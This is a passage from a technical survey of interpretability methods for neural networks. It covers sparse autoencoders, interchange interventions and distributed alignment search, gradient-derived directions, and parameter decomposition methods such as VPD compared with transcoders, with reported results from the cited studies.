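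In a further test, where 75% of the inputs contained just one feature, more of the autoencoders found true features, but many still did not. The penalty cannot fully explain these failures, because if every feature has strength 1, it averages 1.25 for the true directions and 1.41 for the merged ones. Some of these runs probably got stuck in a worse solution. The example is also extreme. Ten colours and ten shapes would give a hundred combinations, each much rarer than the individual features, and according to the post, autoencoders should then do better. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) allows such tests with hundreds of thousands of planted features, including hierarchies (every poodle is also a dog) and very uneven frequencies.

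### Tests on board games

Networks trained on board games are a step closer to real networks because nobody plants their features. Labelled probes have already shown that the network represents the board. In an early attempt in 2024, an autoencoder with 1,024 latents, trained on a new copy of Othello-GPT, had accurate latents for only 9 of the 180 tile properties that linear probes could read with an AUROC above 0.9. All nine detected whether a tile was empty, which depends only on whether anyone has played there and not on which discs have flipped. Using earlier layers and separate weights for the encoder and decoder raised the count to 33.

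In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test, training more than 500 autoencoders on the original Othello-GPT and another 500 on a network of the same design that had learned chess from 16 million human games. They used two scores based on F1, which is high only if a detector rarely fires wrongly and rarely misses.

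The first score, coverage, asks whether single latents match single facts about the board. For each fact, such as "there is a knight on f3", it takes the latent that detects it best and averages the F1 scores. The second, board reconstruction, asks whether the latents contain the board between them. It uses every latent that is right about some fact at least 95% of the time when it fires, predicts that fact whenever such a latent is active, and compares the predicted board with the real one. The best results were:

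| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The autoencoders captured most of the board, but seldom with one latent per tile. A latent that fires only for a particular arrangement of several neighbouring tiles reliably indicates the state of each tile, but it does not fire when a tile has the same state in a different arrangement. Many such latents together can rebuild the board. This fits the arithmetic above, in which one latent for a common combination gives a sparser code than separate latents for its parts.

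Whether this counts as failure depends on which features the network uses. Othello-GPT has to predict legal moves, and whether a move is legal depends on how several tiles are arranged, so it may use some of the combinations as features. But it also uses the probe directions for single tiles, since changing them changes the moves it predicts, and the autoencoders mostly missed those directions.

One clear advantage of autoencoders over probes is that they need no labels. The Othello probes of 2022 failed because of their labels. Karvonen and colleagues report that the interpretable latents in their autoencoders typically described the board from the point of view of the player to move. They also found chess latents that described more than single squares, including one that fired when a rook threatened a queen, wherever the two pieces stood.

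Tests against known board states revealed differences between autoencoders that the usual measures missed. Without labels, researchers judge an autoencoder by how many latents are active and how well the original network performs on the rebuilt activations. Dictionaries with 4,096 and 8,192 latents looked equally good on these measures, but the larger ones had better board scores. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) compared eight designs on Othello-GPT, each with 8,192 latents, of which roughly 180 to 260 were active at a time. The designs' board reconstruction scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.94, so autoencoders that are about equally sparse can differ widely in what they recover.

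### Towards Monosemanticity

Feature directions in a language model can't be checked against a known state, as they can in a model trained on a board game. Much of the later interest in sparse autoencoders goes back to an experiment by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic on a very small language model, a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, trained on 100 billion tokens of text.

Researchers had first tried to avoid the problem by training networks without superposition. They made the activations so sparse that only one neuron could be active at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. To see why, suppose a network has one neuron that can be on or off, and the input always has exactly one of four equally likely features, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for feature A, the network predicts perfectly when A is present and otherwise has to guess among three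 tokens. Its average cross-entropy is ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron is polysemantic and fires for both A and B, the network always has to guess between two tokens, but its average loss is lower, at ln 2, or 0.69.

The team therefore left the transformer unchanged and trained autoencoders on 8 billion of its activations. They chose a simple autoencoder partly because stronger algorithms might recover features that the network itself cannot read. The smallest dictionary had 512 latents and the largest had 131,072, or 256 per neuron. Most of the analysis concerned one with 4,096 latents. The team excluded 168 of these that never fired on 100 million examples and another 292 that fired on fewer than one in a million.

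One latent that they studied closely responded to Arabic script. The checks they used on it have become standard.

The researchers started with text on which the latent was active. They took examples from its whole range of activity, because many polysemantic neurons seem to respond to one thing when judged only by their strongest examples.

They then measured specificity, meaning how often the concept is present when the latent fires. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. This share rose from 25% when the latent was barely active to 98% when it was strongly active. Sensitivity, meaning how often the latent fires when the concept is present, was lower. For example, the latent did not fire on the Arabic prefix for "the", but a different latent did. No single neuron corresponded to the latent. The neuron with the most similar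 activity responded to a mixture of languages other than English.

Finally, they intervened on the latent. Ablating it made the network worse at predicting Arabic characters. To steer the network, they gave it the numbers from 1 to 10, which it would normally continue, and held the latent at its highest observed value. The network then generated text that matched their interpretation. These interventions are stronger evidence than the examples because the autoencoder learns only from activations, not from what the network does with them, so its training could not have built in a sensible effect on the output.

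The Arabic latent was an easy case that the team had picked by hand. To find out whether typical latents were as clear, team member Adam Jermyn rated a random sample without knowing which items were latents and which were neurons. He scored 412 ranges of activity from 162 latents and neurons on a scale of 0 to 14. The score reflected how confident he was in an interpretation, how well it fitted the examples and the effects on the output, and how specific it was. The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he could not form any hypothesis. The sample was small and the only rater was on the team, but the difference is very large.

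Some latents responded to things few people would have thought to label. One responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, and another to base64 strings that decode to ordinary text.

The team could not say how much of the network they had explained. When they replaced the neurons' activity with the rebuilt version, the network kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the neurons provide. The largest dictionary raised this to 94.5%. A one-layer network is unusually easy to check because each latent acts almost directly on the output, whereas in a deeper network many later layers can change a latent's effect.

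### Descriptions written by machine

Researchers can't read examples for thousands of latents themselves, so they have a language model do much of the work. Bricken and colleagues had Claude read 49 pieces of text marked with a latent's activity and write a short description. In a separate conversation, Claude received only the description and predicted how active the latent would be on each token of about 60 new pieces. The latent's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. Claude also used the descriptions to judge which tokens a latent or neuron made more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

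A serious weakness of the correlation score is that it can be high even when the network has learned nothing. The team shuffled all the weights of the transformer, which destroyed whatever it had learned, and trained an autoencoder on the result. The median latent from the shuffled network scored higher than the median latent from the trained one. Many of the shuffled network's latents fired on only one particular token, which makes them very easy to describe. The judgements about output tokens were no more accurate than guessing for the shuffled network, and the human ratings also distinguished it from the trained one. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports that standard measures of autoencoder quality are broadly similar for random and trained transformers of various sizes. In the board games, by contrast, the random network did far worse on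 every score. A good machine score shows that a latent has a simple description, but not that the network learned the concept.

### Deeper language models

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, worked in parallel on two deeper models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M (70 and 410 million parameters). They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, which has no neurons to serve as a baseline, so they compared the latents with other sets of directions. These included random directions and directions found by PCA and by independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose readings are distributed as differently as possible from a bell curve.

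GPT-4 wrote the descriptions, and GPT-3.5 predicted activity from them. In the early layers, latents scored well above all the alternatives. By layer 4, ICA scored about as well, and in the final layer the autoencoder had almost no advantage. The scoring method may be partly responsible, because latents in late layers are often easier to understand from the tokens they promote than from the text they respond to, and both models were given only the text. The scores were also modest. The first five latents in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

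The interventions gave clearer results. One latent fired only on apostrophes, and ablating it mainly lowered the probability the network gave to "s" as the next token, as in "let's". A larger test used sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the network should complete with "Bob". The team ran Pythia-410M on this sentence and on a version with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob". They then set latents in the first run, one after another, to their values from the second, and measured how close the network's predictions came to those in the second run. They needed fewer and smaller changes than with PCA directions. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, which suggests that sparsity helps isolate what the network uses for a task.

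Cunningham and colleagues also looked for the best penalty weight. As they raised it, reconstruction got steadily worse and the latents got steadily sparser, but no setting stood out. They took this as some evidence that there may be no single correct way to split the activations into sparse parts.

Their dictionaries also left out information the network uses. When the team replaced the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the reconstructed ones, the network's perplexity on ordinary text rose from 25 to 40. This is roughly the difference between choosing among 25 equally likely next tokens and choosing among 40. The information is lost partly because the loss counts all reconstruction errors of the same size equally, whether or not later layers use the missing part.

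## Directions chosen for their causal effect

Researchers who use probes or sparse autoencoders choose directions by what the activations contain, then check whether the network uses them. They can instead select directions by their effect on the output, favouring a direction only if changing the activation along it changes the network's answer in a way they specified beforehand.

### Swapping part of an activation

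The basic experiment is the interchange intervention, also known as activation patching. It tests a hypothesis about the algorithm a network follows, such as "work out whether A is true, then combine that with B". The researcher runs the network on one input, the source, and records the activation. The researcher then runs it on a different input, the base, but replaces part of the activation with the same part of the source's. If the hypothesis is right and that part holds A, the network should give the output that the algorithm gives when the value of A comes from the source and everything else comes from the base. If it does so for every pair of inputs, the network behaves as if that part of the activation held A.

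Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example with two inputs, where 1 means true and 0 means false. The network should answer "true" only if both inputs are true. It computes two hidden numbers,

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and answers "true" if their sum is above 1.8. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Swapping whatever holds the first input should turn the answer from "false" to "true". Swapping h₁ alone does not work, because it gives 0.60 and 0.94, which add up to only 1.54. Swapping along the direction (0.94, 0.34) gives 0.60 and 1.28, which add up to 1.88, so the answer is "true". The activation does contain the first input, but neither hidden number holds it alone.

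### Distributed alignment search

In that example one can read the direction from the weights. For larger networks, Geiger and colleagues proposed distributed alignment search, which finds it by gradient descent. The method learns a rotation R that gives the activation new coordinates, a few of which stand for the variable in the algorithm. The swap is

h′ = R⁻¹(m ∘ Rh_s + (1 − m) ∘ Rh_b)

where h_b and h_s are the base and source activations, m is a list with a 1 for each coordinate to swap and a 0 for the others, and ∘ multiplies entry by entry. R⁻¹ undoes the rotation, and the network continues from h′. With only one swapped coordinate, the formula becomes

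h′ = h_b + (h_s·d − h_b·d)d

where d is a direction of length 1. The reading along d takes its value from the source, and the rest of the activation stays the same. As *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains, the method also sets aside coordinates for activity that has nothing to do with the algorithm. An algorithm with two variables needs two separate sets of coordinates, and each set can take its values from a different source.

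The loss is the cross-entropy

L = −Σ log p(y* | h′)

summed over pairs of inputs, where y* is the algorithm's answer after the swap and p is the probability that the network gives to that answer. The network's weights stay frozen and only R changes. The researcher still chooses the algorithm, the layer and the number of coordinates.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes that a score of 1 for every variable means all possible interventions have the same effect in the network as in the algorithm.

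Geiger and colleagues tested the method on a task called hierarchical equality. The input is four objects, and the answer is "true" if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. For example, A, A, B, B and A, B, C, D are both "true", while A, B, C, C is "false". They trained a three-layer network with 16 neurons per layer until it solved the task perfectly, then compared three algorithms that also solve it. The first computes whether each pair matches, the second does this only for the left pair, and the third just stores the first object and leaves all the work to the last step. With eight coordinates per variable, the accuracies were:

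| Variables in the algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Whether the left pair matches | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Two coordinates per variable were enough for the rotation to reach 0.97 for the first algorithm in layer 1. A search through groups of whole neurons reached only 0.60, and guessing would score about 0.5. The rotation's scores are the best of three runs, measured on the data used to fit it.

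Coordinates with a perfect score may still not represent the variable being tested. The team also studied BERT-base, a language model with about 110 million parameters, after training it to judge whether one sentence implies another. The sentences differed by one word, such as "taxi" and "car". Coordinates in layer 9 behaved exactly like a variable for whether the first word implies the second. But a second rotation split them almost perfectly into one part for each word, with an accuracy of up to 0.98, so BERT had apparently stored the two words there rather than the relation between them. The same check on the small network gave about 0.5, so its coordinates did represent whether the left pair matched.

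### A step up to seven billion parameters

Each activation in a large model has thousands of coordinates, so trying every possible number of coordinates would take too long. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, a version of DAS that learns how many to use. It lets the entries of m take values between 0 and 1 during training and gradually forces them towards 0 or 1.

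They applied it to Alpaca, a version of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA trained to follow instructions. The prompt gave a price range and an amount, and told the model to answer yes only if the amount was in the range. With a range of $1.30 to $8.55, for instance, the answer is yes for $3.50 and no for $9.50. Alpaca got 85% right. The team tested four algorithms, each of which would solve the task perfectly:

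| Variables in the algorithm | Best accuracy | Accuracy with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower bound | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The range itself | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The first two algorithms fit much better than the others, and they are compatible, since the second only adds a variable to the first. The rotation also generalized to new prompts. After fitting it on the range $5.49 to $8.49, the team tested it on $2.51 to $5.51 and got an accuracy of 0.95. Accuracy was 0.83 both when they added irrelevant text before the instruction and when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of yes or no.

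These tests matter because the search has many adjustable parameters, 16.8 million in the rotation alone. As a further check, the team ran the same search on a LLaMA with random weights.

In the untrained model's first layer, accuracy reached 69%, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 66%. Accuracy fell to 0% on the new prompts. A score of around 0.7, roughly what the two poorer algorithms achieved in Alpaca, is therefore weak evidence.

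The task is also very narrow. The model compares one number with two others and answers in one word. The team used only ranges between $2.50 and $7.50 wide because Alpaca made too many mistakes on others. Someone has to think of the right algorithm before the search can find a match for it. Wu and colleagues point out that a failed search does not prove a network lacks a causal structure, since the structure might be non-linear or belong to an algorithm nobody proposed.

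### Swaps that work through a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that a swap can have the predicted effect even if the network does not normally use the direction. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x. It has three hidden units with the values (x, 0, x), and its output is

0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The third unit carries the signal. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning it is always 0 but would affect the output if something changed it.

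Suppose we swap along the direction halfway between the first two units, with 1 as the base input and 5 as the source input. The base activation is (1, 0, 1) and the source activation is (5, 0, 5). The swap produces (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would be if the direction carried the input. This happens because the first unit's activation differs between the two inputs and the second unit's activation affects the output.

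They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, which has about 124 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, like those that Cunningham and colleagues used with Pythia-410M. Earlier work had shown that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find one direction for this position among the MLP's neurons and another in the residual stream. They measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name each swap removed, where more than 100% means that the preference reversed on average:

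| What they swapped | MLP, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that later computation reads | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 dimensions, so its activation can move in at least 2,304 dimensions without changing the layer's output. Removing the MLP direction's component in those dimensions eliminated most of the direction's effect. The residual-stream direction lost little of its effect without the corresponding component, which the team defined using the three attention heads that mainly read the signal. The team also found an effective direction in the MLP after replacing its weights with random ones, which is strong evidence that such directions need not reflect anything the layer learned.

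Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test also rejects correct directions. In the copying network, they removed the part of the third unit's direction that cannot affect the output, and the swap from 1 to 5 then gave only 1.8. This result depends on leaving the remaining direction shorter than length 1. Rescaling it to length 1 gives 5 again, but so does rescaling the remainder of the misleading direction. Only one dimension of this network's activation affects the output, so the test cannot distinguish the two directions.

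Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the GPT-2 result. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Their own search got 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, so removing nearly half of the preference is a large effect for one component. The two teams also disagree about a factual recall test in the larger GPT-2 XL, where each direction was fitted to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues argue that such a direction has only learned to return the source's answer and would probably fail on other facts.

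The dispute is partly about whether "illusion" is the right word, but both teams located the name-position signal in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching there because every update at a given token passes through it. They also recommend checking a direction by more than its effect on the output.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

Distributed alignment search allows only rotations, but the underlying theory allows any reversible map between activations and variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this restriction, one can align any network with any algorithm for the same task. The proof assumes that:

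- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- different inputs always produce different activations;
- some activation at every layer produces each possible output;
- the steps of the algorithm fit the order of the layers;
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, the activation then identifies the input, so a flexible enough map can compute the algorithm's variables from it and output an activation that produces the required answer. The map performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

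Their experiments also covered networks that could not do the task, which the theorem does not. On hierarchical equality, a flexible map scored over 80% on an untrained network. In trained networks, it was almost perfect at every layer for the algorithms that track matching pairs, so the drop after the first layer disappeared. The team also tested Pythia models of 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters on the sentences about two people. Only the two larger models learned the task, yet the flexible maps reached 100% on untrained models of every size.

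Assuming that the network represents its variables linearly makes the test informative again, because a rotation cannot carry out an arbitrary computation. In Pythia-410M, the accuracy of rotations rose during training roughly as the model's own performance did. But the assumption needs independent evidence, since a test that relies on linear representations cannot establish that they exist. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly, although such representations do occur in small recurrent networks.

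Linearity is not a complete safeguard either. Geiger and colleagues found that rotations could raise accuracy in untrained networks once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input, which is a concern for large models. Testing on new kinds of input helps, since the flexible maps of Sutter and colleagues failed on names absent from their training data, and the alignments in the untrained LLaMA failed on new prompts.

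### Directions built from gradients

Gradients offer a more direct way to find directions that affect the output. Suppose the next word could be "she" or "he". The gradient of

log p("she") − log p("he")

with respect to the activation points in the direction that raises the model's preference for "she" fastest. Averaging over many sentences gives one direction, with no need to propose an algorithm. In GPT-2 Small, Makelov and colleagues took a similar gradient of how strongly later attention heads favoured one name over the other. Its cosine with the residual-stream direction from distributed alignment search was 0.78, and swapping along it also reversed the model's preference on average.

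GRADIEND uses gradients with respect to the model's weights, so its direction lies in the space of weights, not activations. Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *The GRADIEND Python Package*, describe how it works. For each sentence, the method computes one gradient for the actual word and one for an alternative. An encoder compresses a gradient S into a single number, and a decoder expands that number into a list of weight changes:

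z = tanh(a·S + b)

T̂ = c + zv

Training adjusts a, b, c and v to minimise the squared error between T̂ and the difference between the two gradients. Adding a multiple of the decoder's output to the weights changes the model permanently. The software tries several multiples and by default picks the largest that keeps general language performance close to the original model's.

*GRADIEND* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) used the method to reduce gender, racial and religious bias while preserving other abilities. The software paper tested two versions of BERT-base, with about 110 and 180 million parameters. A sentiment feature clearly separated the positive and negative words used in training, but separated new words less well. Another experiment linked "Muslim" with negative sentiment in the multilingual version. The paper treats this link as a hypothesis because the experiment had no control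 features.

*Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) made a broader comparison, covering 15 tasks and ten open-weight language models. It combined three kinds of data (activations, gradients with respect to activations, and gradients with respect to weights) with two ways of extracting a feature (averaging differences, or training an encoder and decoder as in GRADIEND). It also included pretrained sparse autoencoders, but not distributed alignment search.

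Averaged activation differences were best at detecting a concept, while averaged weight gradients were best at changing the model's behaviour. GRADIEND's encoder and decoder were consistently worse at detection than simple averaging, and did not consistently improve control. Averaged activation gradients gave most of the improvement in control without changing the weights. This fits the earlier example of "cat" and "happy", where the best direction for reading a feature differed from the best one for writing it. Timing may also contribute to this difference, because the activation methods use the model's state after it has read "she" or "he", whereas an intervention has to act before the model produces the word.

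## Decomposing a network's weights instead of its activations

Probes, sparse autoencoders and interchange interventions all look for directions in a network's activations. Activations are the results of a computation that the weights carry out, so even a correct list of directions does not explain how the network computes one feature from another. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) therefore proposed splitting up the weights instead, an approach called parameter decomposition. They also doubted that sparsity alone identifies the units a network uses. The autoencoders that learned "green circle" instead of "green" and "circle" illustrate this problem.

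### What a part of the weights looks like

All of a network's weights together form one long list of numbers. A parameter decomposition splits this list into several lists of the same length that add up to it. Ideally, each part does one job, and the network needs only a few parts on any input. Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The weights involved may lie in many neurons and several layers, but together they form one part. Removing that part should change the output when the network uses the fact, and not otherwise.

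For example, the weight table W of the toy network with three features in two dimensions can be split into three parts, each of which keeps one feature's column and has zeros elsewhere. If only feature 1 is on, at strength 1, the whole network outputs (1, 0, 0), as before. With only the first part, the readings are 1, 0 and 0, so the output is the same. Removing only the second part, or half of the second and half of the third, also leaves the output unchanged.

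Each of these tables has rank one, meaning it is a column u multiplied by a row vᵀ. For an input x it returns (v·x)u, so it reads the input along v and writes the result along u. Each table therefore supplies two feature directions, v for reading and u for writing, which can differ.

### From attributions to random masks

Braun and colleagues wanted to split a network's weights into parts that add up to the original weights. They wanted the network to need as few parts as possible on any input, and each part to be simple, meaning that it has low rank and involves few layers. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, uses gradients to estimate how much each part contributes to the output. It then runs the network with only the k parts that have the highest estimates, and trains those parts to reproduce the original output. Other terms in the loss penalise complicated parts and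 any difference between the sum of the parts and the original weights.

On a toy network with five features in two dimensions, the parts matched the true columns with an average cosine of 0.998. They were about 11% too short, much like the shrinkage in sparse autoencoders. A harder test used a network that computes x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons, so the functions have to share neurons. The method found a part for each of the 100 functions, although some parts also contained a little of a second function. This mixing was more common when the neurons were spread over two layers.

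*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) identified three obstacles to using this method on larger networks. Every part takes as much memory as the whole network. The researcher has to choose k in advance, and the method works only for a narrow range of settings. Gradients are also often a poor guide to the effect of removing a part.

Their replacement splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one parts:

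W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + …

A matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns holds about 2.4 million numbers, but a rank-one part of it can be described with only 3,840. The decomposition can have more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, which superposition requires. In the three-feature example, W has only two rows, so a standard factorisation such as singular value decomposition could find at most two parts.

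A helper network then predicts the importance g of each part for the current input, on a scale from 0 to 1. In this version, each part has its own tiny helper, which receives only the reading V·x. Training multiplies each part by a mask,

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the mask is 1 and the part stays in full. If g is 0, the mask equals r, so any fraction of the part may disappear. With g = 0.4 and r = 0.5, the mask is 0.7.

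The loss has three main terms. The first measures how far the sum of the parts is from W, the second measures how much the masked network's output differs from the original, and the third is the sum of the importances. The third term pushes every g towards 0, and the second pushes it back up for parts needed to reproduce the original output, so nobody has to choose k.

Bushnaq and colleagues recovered the known parts of all the earlier toy networks without the shrinkage. The new method also worked on two networks that the old one could not handle, one with an extra matrix in its hidden layer and one with more layers. They concluded that the method had removed the main barriers to decomposing language models.

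### Why random masks were not enough

This conclusion turned out to be too optimistic. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, report that random masks were enough for many toy networks but led to several problems in language models. They had underestimated one of the four properties that they now require:

- The parts add up to the network's weights.
- The network needs only a few of them on any input.
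- One can remove the unneeded parts in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output.
- Each part is as simple as possible.

The requirement about combinations rules out fake explanations. Without it, one could invent a separate part for each training text, built to give the right output for that text, and call it the only part needed there. One more part, never counted as needed, would make the parts add up to the network's weights. This decomposition would be a lookup table and would explain nothing about the network. The requirement also detects pairs of parts that cancel each other out, because removing just one would change the output even if removing both might not.

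Random masks test only typical combinations. In language models decomposed this way, Bushnaq and colleagues found values of r that made the masked network's predictions worse than random, even though r affects only parts that the helper scores as at least partly unneeded.

The gap between typical and worst-case error can grow with the size of the network. Suppose a network has n unneeded parts, half of which nudge some output up by a small amount e and half down by e. With random masks, the nudges mostly cancel out, leaving a typical error of e√(n/12). The worst mask keeps every upward nudge and removes every downward one, for an error of ne/2. The worst error is about 11 times the typical one with 40 parts and about 173 times with 10,000.

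Their new method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), keeps the random masks and adds a loss for masks chosen to make the output differ most from the original. It uses gradient ascent to choose r for these masks, then trains the parts and the helper to reduce the difference. It takes three ascent steps for each update of the parts. It keeps the values of r from one batch of text to the next, so they are less likely to fit the quirks of a single text.

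That restriction matters because requiring robustness to every possible mask would be too strict. Superposed features always interfere a little, and the worst mask could combine thousands of individually harmless errors, as in the calculation above. Bushnaq and colleagues want to penalise flaws that affect many texts, but they do not know how much robustness is enough.

VPD also penalises parts that the network needs often. A rank-one part can serve two unrelated computations, for example one when its reading is positive and another when it is negative. The penalty is larger for one part that the network needs half the time than for two parts that it needs a quarter of the time each, which favours separating the two computations.

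### Results on a 67-million-parameter language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them in the 24 matrices they decomposed. They allowed for 38,912 parts, of which about 10,000 were used. The network needed an average of 205 of these at each token.

The original network had a cross-entropy of 2.71 on new text. The parts together scored 2.72, and random masks raised this to 2.84. Keeping only the parts with an importance above 0 gave 2.94, which the original network had reached after about 12% of its training.

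The deliberately bad masks did much more damage. The team measured the damage with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the masked network predicts exactly what the original does and rises as their predictions move apart. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a bad mask, 3.84 after 80 and 25.3 after 160. A network that gave all 50,277 tokens equal probability would score at most ln 50,277, or 10.8. So even after adversarial training, some masks still make the network's predictions worse than giving every token equal probability, although a short search does not find them.

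The stricter test can still expose misleading explanations. In one example, the network had to predict the closing bracket in "< u , v >". A search for a small set of parts that could do this with everything else switched off found a set of 14, but this set failed completely under adversarial masks. A larger set that passed the adversarial test included parts that move information about the opening bracket between tokens through the attention layers. Removing the relevant output parts of one attention layer from the original network lowered the probability of the correct bracket from 0.547 to 0.015.

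The attention results are also useful because an attention layer's function may be spread over several of its heads, which work in parallel. One pair of parts made several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing one of the pair sharply reduced that attention, while removing other parts of the same matrix had little effect.

### Comparison with transcoders

The main alternative to VPD is a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to compute a layer's output from its input. A cross-layer transcoder also contributes to the outputs of later layers. Because transcoders use a wider layer than the original and often a different activation function, they may compute the same output differently from the network. VPD, by contrast, only decomposes the network's own weights.

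When the team replaced all four MLP layers at once, VPD raised the cross-entropy less than transcoders did at the same sparsity, for all three ways of counting active parts. But VPD was trained on the network's final output, while the transcoders were trained to match each layer separately. VPD's lead disappeared when the transcoders were also trained on the final output.

The transcoders then depended heavily on test conditions. A transcoder in a later layer can receive either the original network's activations or activations that already contain errors from earlier transcoders. The increases in cross-entropy for single-layer transcoders were:

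| Method | Tested on original activations | Tested on activations with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on activations with errors | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | about 0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

The best transcoders outperform VPD in the conditions they were trained for but fail in the other condition. This suggests that they partly learned to compensate for one another's errors rather than to reproduce what each layer computes.

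The team measured interpretability with an intruder test, in which a language model sees several texts where a part is active and one where it is not, and has to pick out the odd one. VPD's parts scored about as well as transcoders trained to match each layer, and better than transcoders trained on the final output. But VPD scored much lower without a cut-off that ignores tokens where a part's importance is 0.1 or less. The cut-off seems reasonable, since dropping those weak activations raises the cross-entropy only from 2.94 to 2.95.

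Agreement between repeated runs is less encouraging. The team decomposed the same network from different random starts and matched each direction to the most similar one in another run. The average cosines were:

| Method | Average best match |
|---|---|
| VPD, reading directions | 0.52 |
| VPD, writing directions | 0.48 |
| VPD, whole rank-one parts | 0.28 |
| Single-layer transcoders trained to match each layer | 0.81 |
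| Single-layer transcoders trained on the final output | 0.44 |

Before training, VPD's directions scored 0.13 and its whole parts 0.01, so the runs do find something in common. But the agreement is only partial, since a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally good decompositions. If so, the directions from one run give only one possible account of the network.

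### Editing by hand and the cost of the helper

If a part has one function, changing it should affect only that function. Bushnaq and colleagues picked a part in the third layer that was active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)". They replaced its writing direction with one that promotes the letter "o", to make the network produce surprised faces. The edit worked, with some side effects on other text.

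The team compared the manual edit with LoRA, a standard way to fine-tune a model by training a small low-rank change to its weights. A LoRA trained on ten examples disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit did, but disturbed the rest of the data more. A LoRA trained on 947 examples disturbed both less. The team had chosen emoticons because the network had a few parts devoted to them, so the result shows that such an edit is possible but not that it would usually work.

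VPD is also expensive. The tiny helpers used on toy networks have given way to a single transformer with eight blocks, each 2,048 numbers wide, with an inner MLP layer of 8,192. Leaving out minor terms, the weights in each block number

4 × 2,048² + 2 × 2,048 × 8,192 ≈ 50 million

so the eight blocks hold about 403 million, six times as many as the entire network under study. The helper's input and output layers add about 136 million, and the rank-one parts another 121 million. In total, training adjusts about 660 million numbers to decompose 28 million.

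Nobody has established how large the helper must be, but Bushnaq and colleagues expect it to grow with the network. At the same ratio, the blocks for an 8-billion-parameter model would need about 48 billion weights. The helper also makes the explanation harder to check, because it is a large network that nobody has interpreted. It reads activations from every layer and from the whole passage, including tokens after the one in question.

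The resulting account of the computation is still incomplete. The team can trace how strongly one part influences another, but has not worked out the full calculation that connects them through the network's activation functions. The team also has no general measure of how simple a part is, so it uses rank and frequency as substitutes.

### A return to activations in larger models

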